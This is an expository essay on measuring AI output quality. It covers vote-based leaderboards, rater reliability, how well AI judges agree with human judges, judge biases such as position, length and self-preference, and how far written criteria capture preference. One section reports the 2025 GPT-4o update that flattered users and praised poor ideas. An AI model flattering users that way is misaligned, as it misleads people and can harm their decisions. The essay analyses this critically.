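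Participants rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an overall index of quality when it carried the AI label, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But their average bids under the two labels differed by only 0.2 cents in money and 0.04 minutes in time. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even their bids were much the same under both labels. Abel and Johnson conclude that people's bias against AI when they assess writing may not carry over into their behaviour.

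Another possible explanation is that the label did lower bids, by about as much as we would expect from the drop in ratings, but the experiment didn't detect it. In their data, participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid about 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should go with bids about 1.3 cents lower. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small difference.

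The bids also measured how much people wanted to know what happened next, which isn't the same as how good they thought the story was. Many people have finished a thriller they wouldn't recommend. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether people would have started a story with an AI label, because everyone had already read part of the story.

A study of practical rather than literary text also found no clear link between people's style ratings and how much they would pay. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 people to rate answers from four anonymous AI models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.1. The tasks were explaining an economic concept, drafting an email to a manager and comparing two holidays. Participants then chose a model and bid up to $15 for access to it. Bids were 52 cents higher for each additional point on a seven-point style scale,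 but the 95% confidence interval runs from 76 cents lower to $1.79 higher. The average bid was $6.70, so the result is compatible with either no premium for style or a substantial one.

Karim interprets the bids to mean that users now expect good prose and won't pay extra for it. That could be true, but the study gives it little support. Karim never carried out the transactions, so the bids were hypothetical. Each person also bid only for the model she had chosen, so we don't know how much less she would have offered for one whose prose she disliked. And ratings of style and usefulness had a correlation of 0.74, which makes it hard to put a separate price on style.

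### Votes on chatbot answers

The best-known leaderboard built on users' choices is Arena, which launched as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes for the better one, declares a tie, or says that both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is voluntary, so the results reflect the views of people who chose to use the site and to vote.

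A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a ranking. It gives each AI model a rating, R, so that the probability of model A beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The formula has the same shape as the one for reward models, but each score belongs to an AI model rather than to a single answer. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared A with C.

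This assumes that one number per model can sum up what voters prefer. If programmers prefer A and poets prefer B, the ranking will depend on how many of each voted. A magazine editor whose readers are poets could then follow the leaderboard and choose the one they like less.

Voters also respond to presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They added differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how each was associated with winning, holding the others constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's bold text relative to its rival's was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The figure was 8% for greater length and 17% for more varied vocabulary.

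Raising even odds by 11% increases the chance of winning only from 50% to about 53%. But many models have similar ratings, so small advantages can change their order. After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. One Mistral model, which formats its answers heavily, fell 33 places.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help readers find what they need, so adjusting for length and formatting may also remove some real differences in quality. The adjusted rankings didn't clearly match independent tests of ability any better than the raw ones. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both. An experiment could test whether bold text itself wins votes by showing different users the same answer with and without it.

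*RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison with ten models and 795 votes, found that models with longer typical answers had higher ratings, even after an adjustment for style. The ratings also correlated with overall progress on a set of automated tests (0.73), so the voters were responding to more than length. But the ratings had almost no relation to scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model with the best AIME score had a tendency that helped it there but made its answers to people short or forced.

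Voters can judge whether an answer is readable much more easily than whether it is true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that voting favours answers that seem helpful but does little to check their accuracy, honesty or safety. A voter's reaction is most of what matters when she asks for a joke. But when she asks whether two medicines are safe together, she doesn't already know the answer, so she may vote for a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one. Averaging thousands of votes won't correct this if most voters lack the same knowledge.

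Developers can also compete for the votes themselves. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises a 2025 report by Singh and colleagues that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version will on average look about 15 points better than it is until new votes correct the error. Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more data on what the site's visitors like.

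### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, trusting its users' preferences over its expert testers' doubts. It came to regret that decision. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and praised poor ideas. Users complained and posted examples, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In trials before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users.

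A defender of consumer choice can reply that a thumbs-up is free and applies to a single answer, so it lacks the main advantage of a real choice. Many of the complaints came from people who had used the new version for longer, and praise that is pleasant once can become tiresome by the twentieth message. On this view, users' choices did settle the matter, but only after users had enough experience.

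That reply works for flattery that people notice. Suppose the model tells a user her business plan is brilliant, and she invests her savings and loses them. She may blame the economy and keep using the model because it has always been encouraging. She would then appear in the company's figures as a satisfied user. The advice is a credence good for her, and the flattery makes its quality even harder to judge.

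### Do the votes record preferences?

All of this assumes that people's votes record preferences they actually have. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue of the ratings developers use to train models. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which people gave nearly random answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. In other cases, people build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Two raters may also mean different things by "helpful", with one rewarding information and the other emotional support.

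Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing sets of ratings. In one set, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, and few people have firm views about a greeting. In the other set, raters scored how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, their scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

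Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because those raters tended to score requests as less harmful. The scale could explain part of this link, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the link is real, collecting more ratings won't cancel the errors, because they tend to go in the same direction.

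Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the raters' inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the requests. An unstable preference can still be informative. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training a model on it can be reasonable. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

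Most importantly for disputes about quality, they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Their evidence comes mainly from scores for single items, many of them about harm, rather than choices between two stories or explanations. Their argument therefore weakens the case for an AI judge trained on ratings of harm more than the case for one that predicts which story readers will pick. Even for stories, though, researchers could show some readers the same pairs twice to find out how many readers have settled preferences.

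Evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests choices between two answers are steadier than judgements of whether an answer is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For a given pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

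The same voters became more critical over time, so the change wasn't simply due to harsher people joining the site. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations. They estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, but across all contests the share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same in the two months, at 20.6% and 19.4%.

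Mill would have expected experience to improve people's judgement. On Arena, experience seems to have changed what people would accept, but not which of two older models they preferred. This suggests that an AI judge trained on old votes would remain a reasonable guide to which of those models people prefer, but would come to rate both too highly. A stable overall ranking doesn't prove that each voter is consistent, since individual changes of mind can cancel out.

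Leaderboards based on votes are still widely used in late 2026, and their operators and critics agree on more than their arguments suggest. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not of accuracy or technical ability. Arena's researchers have published rankings adjusted for length and formatting since 2024. Chen and colleagues recommend recording when people cast each vote and having them regularly judge a fixed set of old models, so that analysts can correct for rising standards. In their data, correcting for drift estimated from other models' contests cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. This correction makes votes from different years comparable, but it doesn't show whether voters picked the true answer.

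## How closely AI judges agree with human judges, and what agreement shows

Leaderboards like Arena rely on people to vote. A developer who wants an AI judge to do the voting usually first compares its verdicts with people's. Several people rate each item in a test set, and the developer combines their ratings into one label by taking the majority or the average. The AI judge then rates the same items. If its verdicts match the labels closely enough, the developer lets it judge new items alone.

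*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential test, compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 50%, then 80% agreement is a kappa of about 0.6. Many of the pairs set a strong chatbot against a weak one, which made the better answer easier to spot.

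### The task and the raters both matter

Later results vary far more. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with people on 20 datasets containing more than 70,000 items. Where people had sorted items into categories, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28. It was 0.84 on a test of whether answers followed instructions, but −0.24 on one set of safety judgements, which means GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. When a model refused to judge sensitive material, the researchers substituted a random answer, which affected some of these scores. People also found the safety judgements difficult, and a single rater's kappa with the raters' combined label was only 0.27.

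Newer models have replaced all 11, and recent figures from medicine are higher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges on medical tasks. In 13 studies that reported percentages, the judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, and 13 reported correlations from 0.40 to 0.94. At most 36 of the 134 studies supplied these figures, so they may overstate agreement if researchers are more likely to report good results than bad ones.

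In the reviewed studies, agreement also depended on how it was measured and what was being judged. One AI judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Another agreed with people 80% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59 because one category was very common. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered.

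The choice of raters can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

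Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were responding to something in common, and carelessness is unlikely to explain this. Their ratings depended partly on which article had been summarized and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, so they may have been rating the news more than the summaries. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the AI judge's did, and a larger judge agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowdworkers. A company could therefore truthfully report that this judge agreed fairly well with people or that it barely agreed with them, depending on which group it used for the comparison.

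AI judges do not generally agree more closely with experts than with non-experts. When Bavaresco and colleagues compared scores on a scale across several datasets, every model's scores were closer to those of the non-experts.

People and AI judges may also find different cases difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with the same 1,600 summaries and 17 small open models. They used a formula from educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness. For each step on a five-point scale, it predicts how likely a rater is to give the higher mark rather than the one below:

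log [P(higher mark) / P(lower mark)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's strictness, δ is how hard it is to earn high marks on that criterion, and τ is how hard that step on the scale is. Cong and colleagues fitted the formula separately to the ratings from people and from AI judges. They called a case hard for a group if its ratings were far from the formula's predictions, which can happen because the raters disagree or because the formula fits badly.

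AI and human judges' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of how hard each case was to judge had a correlation of only 0.09. When the researchers compared only the larger models with experts, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. AI judges had the most trouble with consistency, where 75% of cases were hard for them and 51% were hard for people. People had more trouble with coherence. An editor who checks an AI judge's verdict only when she finds a manuscript difficult would therefore miss many of the cases that are difficult for the AI judge.

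An AI judge and a human judge can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, in which case they may disagree on the next case they judge. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested how AI models behave in difficult scenarios, an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's, but the judge noted only 63% of the good behaviours that most human raters noted.

### Why a better judge can agree less

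Suppose one story in each pair is better, and a human rater picks it in 75% of pairs while an AI judge picks it in 95%. Their errors are independent, so the AI judge is no more likely to be wrong when the rater is wrong. The two agree on 72.5% of pairs, because both are right on 71.25% (0.95 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 1.25% (0.05 × 0.25). A second AI judge that copies all the rater's choices agrees with the rater on 100% of pairs but is right on only 75%. Choosing between the AI judges by their agreement with the rater would therefore select the second, which is less accurate.

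| AI judge | How often it is right | How often it agrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Makes few errors, independent of the rater's | 95% | 72.5% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 75% |
| Repeats three-quarters of the rater's errors and adds many of its own | 60% | 72.5% |
| Copies every choice | 75% | 100% |

A perfect judge agrees with this rater only 75% of the time, so any judge that agrees more often must be repeating some of the rater's errors. The table also includes a judge that is right 60% of the time and has the same agreement rate as the excellent judge, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them.

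Using agreement between two people as a benchmark for the AI judge doesn't solve the problem. Two raters who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 62.5% of pairs. A developer who saw the AI judge agree with a person on 72.5% of pairs might claim that it was better than a human rater. That claim would be wrong if the judge were the one that is right 60% of the time rather than the one that is right 95% of the time.

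Agreement with people is stronger evidence that an AI judge is right when there are separate reasons to trust those people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) asked nine people and two small AI judges to score 300 answers by GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The people's scores were closely aligned, with an average correlation of 0.97. The AI judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score, and were about 23 and 10 points higher than the people's on a 100-point scale. It is hard to believe that all nine people missed merits in GPT-2's answers that two small models found. The AI judges gave the same score three times running for 97% and 92% of the answers, but this consistency doesn't show that their scores were correct.

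### When more raters help

If raters' errors are independent, pooling their votes removes many of them. When five raters are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right in about 90% of pairs. The AI judge that is right 95% of the time then agrees with the majority label in about 86% of pairs, while one that is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of the raters', agrees in about 70%. With 25 such raters, the majority is almost always right, so an AI judge's agreement with the label nearly equals its accuracy.

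Pooling people's labels also makes it easy to compare them unfairly with AI judges. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge labelled 168 images. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the people's average kappa with each other was 0.53. Against the majority of all four, the judge's kappa rose to 0.73. That is higher than the kappa between any two of the people, but nobody had scored the people against a majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combined labels often make AI judges appear to match or beat people when the raters disagree. A fairer method, used in one proposed statistical rule for replacing raters, leaves one person out and scores both that person and the AI judge against the remaining people.

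Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. Suppose a flashy opening fools most raters in one pair out of five, and most raters choose correctly in the other four. A very large panel will then be right in 80% of pairs. An AI judge that is fooled by the same openings, and makes no other mistakes, will agree with the panel every time. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly across the pairs, will agree with the panel in only 77% of them. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and models in their own study may agree because they have similar biases.

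If quality means what subscribers enjoy, though, a taste for flashy openings isn't an error, and agreement with a large, representative panel of subscribers is a good test. But such agreement is a poor way to detect faults that most readers miss, or to measure merit that isn't just what readers prefer.

When AI models form the panel, they may agree with each other much more than they agree with people. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, found a kappa of only 0.17 between human raters. Two leading AI models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 and gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items. A developer who checked one model against the other would have seen respectable agreement, but neither model came close to that level with a person. The models might have seen something that people missed, or learned the same habits from similar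 training data. Li and colleagues describe a related risk in medicine, where an AI judge may overlook an error because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the model that wrote the text.

Researchers can learn more by rechecking disputed cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared an AI judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra on existing test sets. When either judge disagreed with an item's label, a person judged the item again without seeing that label. In two comparisons, the new labels increased GPT-6's lead over JEV by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points, so some of GPT-6's apparent errors were errors in the original labels. Rechecking can catch accidental labelling errors, but not mistakes that the new rater shares with the original raters.

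### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

The person who rechecked those 183 items reached no clear verdict on 36, because both answers were acceptable, neither was, or there was no way to tell. The 183 were mostly disputed items, so the share without a clear verdict would be lower in an ordinary sample. But the usual method of validation gives every item a single correct label, even items like these 36.

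This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a magazine asks its readers whether each of 100 stories is too dark for a general audience. Half are borderline, and a thoughtful reader would accept either answer. When the magazine makes them choose, the readers give the author the benefit of the doubt and say no to all 50. One AI judge gets every clear case right but says yes to the borderline stories. It agrees with the readers on only 50 stories, although all its answers are reasonable. Another AI judge says no to the borderline stories and gets 20 of the clear ones wrong. It agrees with the readers on 80, so a developer who goes by agreement would choose it.

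Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem, which they call indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They compare the usual forced choice with a method in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their account, the answers researchers collect depend on how people understand the question, whether their attention slips, and how they choose when they have to pick one of several reasonable answers. People and AI judges may differ only in how they choose among reasonable answers, as in the example of the dark stories, but a forced choice makes that look like a difference in judgement.

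They tested the idea with five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The result comes from a single dataset, and toxicity may be unusually ambiguous. Their method still depends on people to decide which answers are reasonable, so a bias shared by all the raters would also affect it.

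The method is useful in disputes about artistic merit because it can find that neither side is wrong. If most experienced editors would accept either of the widow stories, an AI judge that picks the tidy one hasn't made an error, and neither has an editor who picks the other. But an AI judge that rates only one of them as publishable has made an error.

### Order, length and self-preference

Some faults in an AI judge can be found without human labels. For example, the order in which two answers appear has no bearing on their quality, so a judge that changes its verdict when they swap places is making a mistake. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. They showed each pair in both orders and allowed the judge to call a tie. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers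 inside a model) chose the same position, first or second, both times in 58 pairs. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did so in 32 pairs, and one with 32 billion did so in 5.

All three models called a tie every time the researchers gave them two identical copies of an ordinary text, but two of them rarely called a tie between different answers that were equally good. In 27 pairs, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also preferred the same answer regardless of order. That preference could be arbitrary, or it could reflect a real difference in the writing that the list of requirements didn't cover. A developer can remove most of the order effect by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer wins twice, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

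Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may be better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* measured the effect of length on judgements of short stories in two families of small models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, at each stage of their training. The untrained Zephyr model was about 5 percentage points more likely to pick a story twice as long as its rival than one of equal length, and training raised this to about 12 points. The OLMo-2 model was less likely to pick the longer story, by about 5 points before training and about 11 points after. Subtracting a standard bonus for length would therefore correct Zephyr's judgements but make OLMo-2's worse. Human voters on the French site Compar:IA also tended to prefer longer answers.

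Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output, or output like its own, above work that is equally good or better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did. For an early version of Claude, the difference was about 25 points. They had too little data to conclude that this was self-preference, and the difference could also mean that people had undervalued the answers. The term applies only when other evidence shows that the rival work was at least as good. Epoch AI, a research group, found such cases in tests of professional work, where models preferred their own output to better human work.

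AI judges may favour their own writing because it is familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text that was easy for the judge to predict, whoever had written it. A model's own writing is easy for it to predict, so it would favour that writing even without recognising it, and hiding the author's name would not prevent the bias. Revealing a name can even push AI judges the other way. Haverals and Martin found that their AI judges favoured texts labelled as human.

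### What moves an AI judge of fiction

A preference for predictable prose would be a serious fault in a judge of fiction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* investigated whether training creates one. Training clearly made the models' own stories more predictable. Zephyr's stories, as measured by a model from another family, were about 24% less surprising per word after training than before. If the same training had given the models a matching preference as judges, they would have favored the kind of bland stories they now wrote.

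When trained judges chose the better of two stories, each judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by an estimated one percentage point at most. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Each judge also read only stories by the other model family, so the study doesn't test self-preference.

The word "creative" caused a much bigger problem. Before training, both models could distinguish a story from the same words in random order when asked which was more creative. After training, every version failed this test, though all of them passed when asked which text was better. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time, and the researchers suggest it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Most of the others tended to pick whichever text came first. A magazine that used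 such a model to look for creative stories would get confident answers that had little to do with creativity, and it might never suspect a problem, because real submissions don't include scrambled text.

These models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested a larger model, DeepSeek R1, by spoiling passages from novels by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. One version of each passage had simpler words, another had no imagery, and others had a flattened rhythm, a generic voice or simpler sentence structure. The last version had all of these faults. The model scored every version out of 10, and Moëll repeated the experiment five times.

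| Change to the passage | Average loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 |
| Voice made generic | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

The model's written reasoning about good passages often included praise for precise word choice. Yet the scores hardly changed when Moëll replaced "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger" in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, and made similar changes elsewhere. An AI judge's stated reasons may therefore be a poor guide to what affects its score. The effects also depended on the author. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4, a difference a critic might well find sensible.

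The comparison between kinds of damage is less secure. Replacing a few words changes a passage less than rewriting all of it in a neutral voice, so the larger loss may simply reflect a larger change. The model may also have recognised the novels, since in a related test it named the author or work for four of five famous literary passages. If it recognised a passage as Morrison's, it might have scored the simpler words more leniently. Moëll had no human readers score the same versions, so we can't tell whether the model's small penalty for simpler words matches readers' judgement or misses something that matters to them.

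### A model and 31 federal judges

When AI and human judges disagree, even a careful experiment with qualified human judges may not show who is wrong. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a military leader of aiding atrocities, and each judge had to uphold or reverse the conviction.

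Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant's character and the precedent, or earlier ruling, that each judge received. The precedent supported either the conviction or its reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal. The precedent was relevant to the legal question, while the experimenters considered the defendant's character irrelevant. A judge might argue, though, that remorse is some evidence of what he intended.

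The federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. By contrast, over 100 runs, GPT-4o was 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made little difference. The judges and GPT-4o disagreed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, while only about 40% of the judges did.

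Whether GPT-4o judged better than the federal judges depends on one's theory of law. It did better by the standard of formalists, who think judges should apply legal rules and precedents regardless of how they feel about the person in front of them. Legal realists think judges do, and sometimes should, depart from the rules when following them would lead to a bad result, so by their standard the federal judges may have shown mercy or good sense that GPT-4o lacked. Running GPT-4o more times or testing more judges would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it would not settle who judged better.

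Posner and Saran say there is no objective standard for deciding who judged better, but they lean towards the federal judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must therefore be worse than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. They repeated the test with newer models and other settings, and 12 of 14 versions were also closer to the students.

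This is validation by agreement again, with federal judges as the standard, and it has the same weakness. The judges may have learned from experience when to make exceptions to a rule, or they may have learned to trust their sympathies. A formalist could say that the students were right about this case because they took the precedent seriously. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which makes sympathy harder to defend as a considered principle. They also had only an hour, and three gave reasons that supported the opposite decision. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it worked from summaries of the longest documents.

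A further experiment could test whether the federal judges made a mistake or disagreed with GPT-4o about the law. Researchers could show each judge both versions of the defendant side by side and ask whether the difference should affect the outcome. Suppose a judge had ruled for the sympathetic defendant because of his remorse. If the judge now said the difference shouldn't matter, the ruling would be a mistake by the judge's own standard, and one that GPT-4o avoided. If the judge said it should, they would be rejecting the standard GPT-4o followed.

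## How much of human judgement can be written down as criteria

The federal judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy, although sympathy seems to have affected their decisions. People often judge by something they don't state, and sometimes they couldn't state it if they tried. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. A cyclist can't explain how she keeps her balance, and mathematicians can agree that a proof is elegant without being able to say why.

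The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished between tacit knowledge that comes from having a body, like the cyclist's, and collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds and newcomers pick up by taking part. A mathematician's sense of elegance is mostly collective, and it is hard to write down partly because the group keeps revising it.

An AI judge often works from a rubric, so it matters how much of people's judgement a rubric can capture. Suppose the magazine editor lists her criteria as clear structure, vivid description, consistent details and a fresh voice. An AI judge could apply all four correctly and still reject the widow story she would choose, if her list omits whatever kept her thinking about the ending. Developers also train models to score well on rubrics, so the models' writing may lack qualities that the rubric leaves out.

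### Programs, criteria and a trained model

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of people's judgement written criteria can capture. It used decisions that people had already made for their own purposes, such as accepting a paper, giving a story an award or voting for a joke, whereas most studies of AI judges ask raters for their opinions. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Only about 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are counted only in totals, including about 219 million reactions to news organisations' tweets.

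The researchers turned these records into 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories on a Reddit writing forum got many votes. They compared three predictors:

- programs, which check things a computer can measure, such as whether code passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are arranged;
- programs plus written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", which a language model scores for each text;
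- a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, which could also use the criteria scores.

For each predictor they report the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The verifiability gap is the improvement from adding written criteria to the programs. The articulability gap is the further improvement from using the trained model. On the story votes, the programs scored 0.609, the criteria raised this to 0.665, and the trained model reached 0.792. To compare tasks, the researchers calculated what share of the trained model's advantage over guessing the criteria could match:

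(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

So 57% of the predictable part of readers' votes could be put into words. The votes are also partly unpredictable, since even the trained model misranks about a fifth of such pairs.

### Estimating the criteria nobody found

The articulability gap would mean little if the researchers had overlooked some good criteria. They searched for criteria with four automatic methods. In one, they showed a language model examples of successful and unsuccessful texts, asked what distinguished them, and then showed it the examples that the resulting criteria got wrong. The searches also drew on more than 53,000 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

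To estimate what the searches had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If nearly every animal in the latest catch belongs to a known species, few species are left to find. The researchers treated criteria as species and used this limit:

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that nobody had made before. Suppose the last round added 0.01 to the score and 40% of its proposals were new. The limit is then 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.007, which is the total that further rounds would add if each added 40% as much as the one before.

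The formula assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so a very valuable criterion that every search missed could make its limit too low. To check the formula, the researchers calculated the limit at 30 earlier points in seven finished searches. The improvement that followed stayed within the limit every time.

On the story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.668, so more criteria of the same kind would hardly narrow the gap. On five other tasks, the limit on what more criteria could add was above 0.05. For predicting which press releases journalists would pick up, that limit was 0.13 and the gap was only 0.025, so an incomplete search for criteria could explain the whole gap.

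### Jokes are easier to explain than stories

The comparisons between fields use the 28 tasks for which Spangher and colleagues had results from a trained model. On average, written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Single tasks vary more than these averages. The figure was 72% for whether a project's maintainers accepted a change to its code.

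| What people decided | Programs | With written criteria | Trained model | Share criteria capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles got prominent places on news homepages | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Which programming answer the asker accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Which jokes got many votes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which accepted papers a conference highlighted | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
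| Which papers other researchers cited most | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Which stories got many votes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Humour is at the top of its range and is closer to journalism than to fiction. Spangher and colleagues had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs alone did badly, but criteria such as misdirection and shareability predicted votes on jokes fairly well. The main exception was moderators' decisions to remove posts from five mostly humorous forums, where criteria captured about 68%.

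"Articulable" has a broad meaning here, though. Someone with no sense of humour couldn't use "shareability" to pick out good jokes, because the word names a reaction without explaining what causes it. The language model that scored the jokes had already learned from its training data what people tend to share. The researchers acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on who judges by the criteria. A high articulable share shows that a short instruction is enough for a well-read judge, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that anyone has reduced humour to rules.

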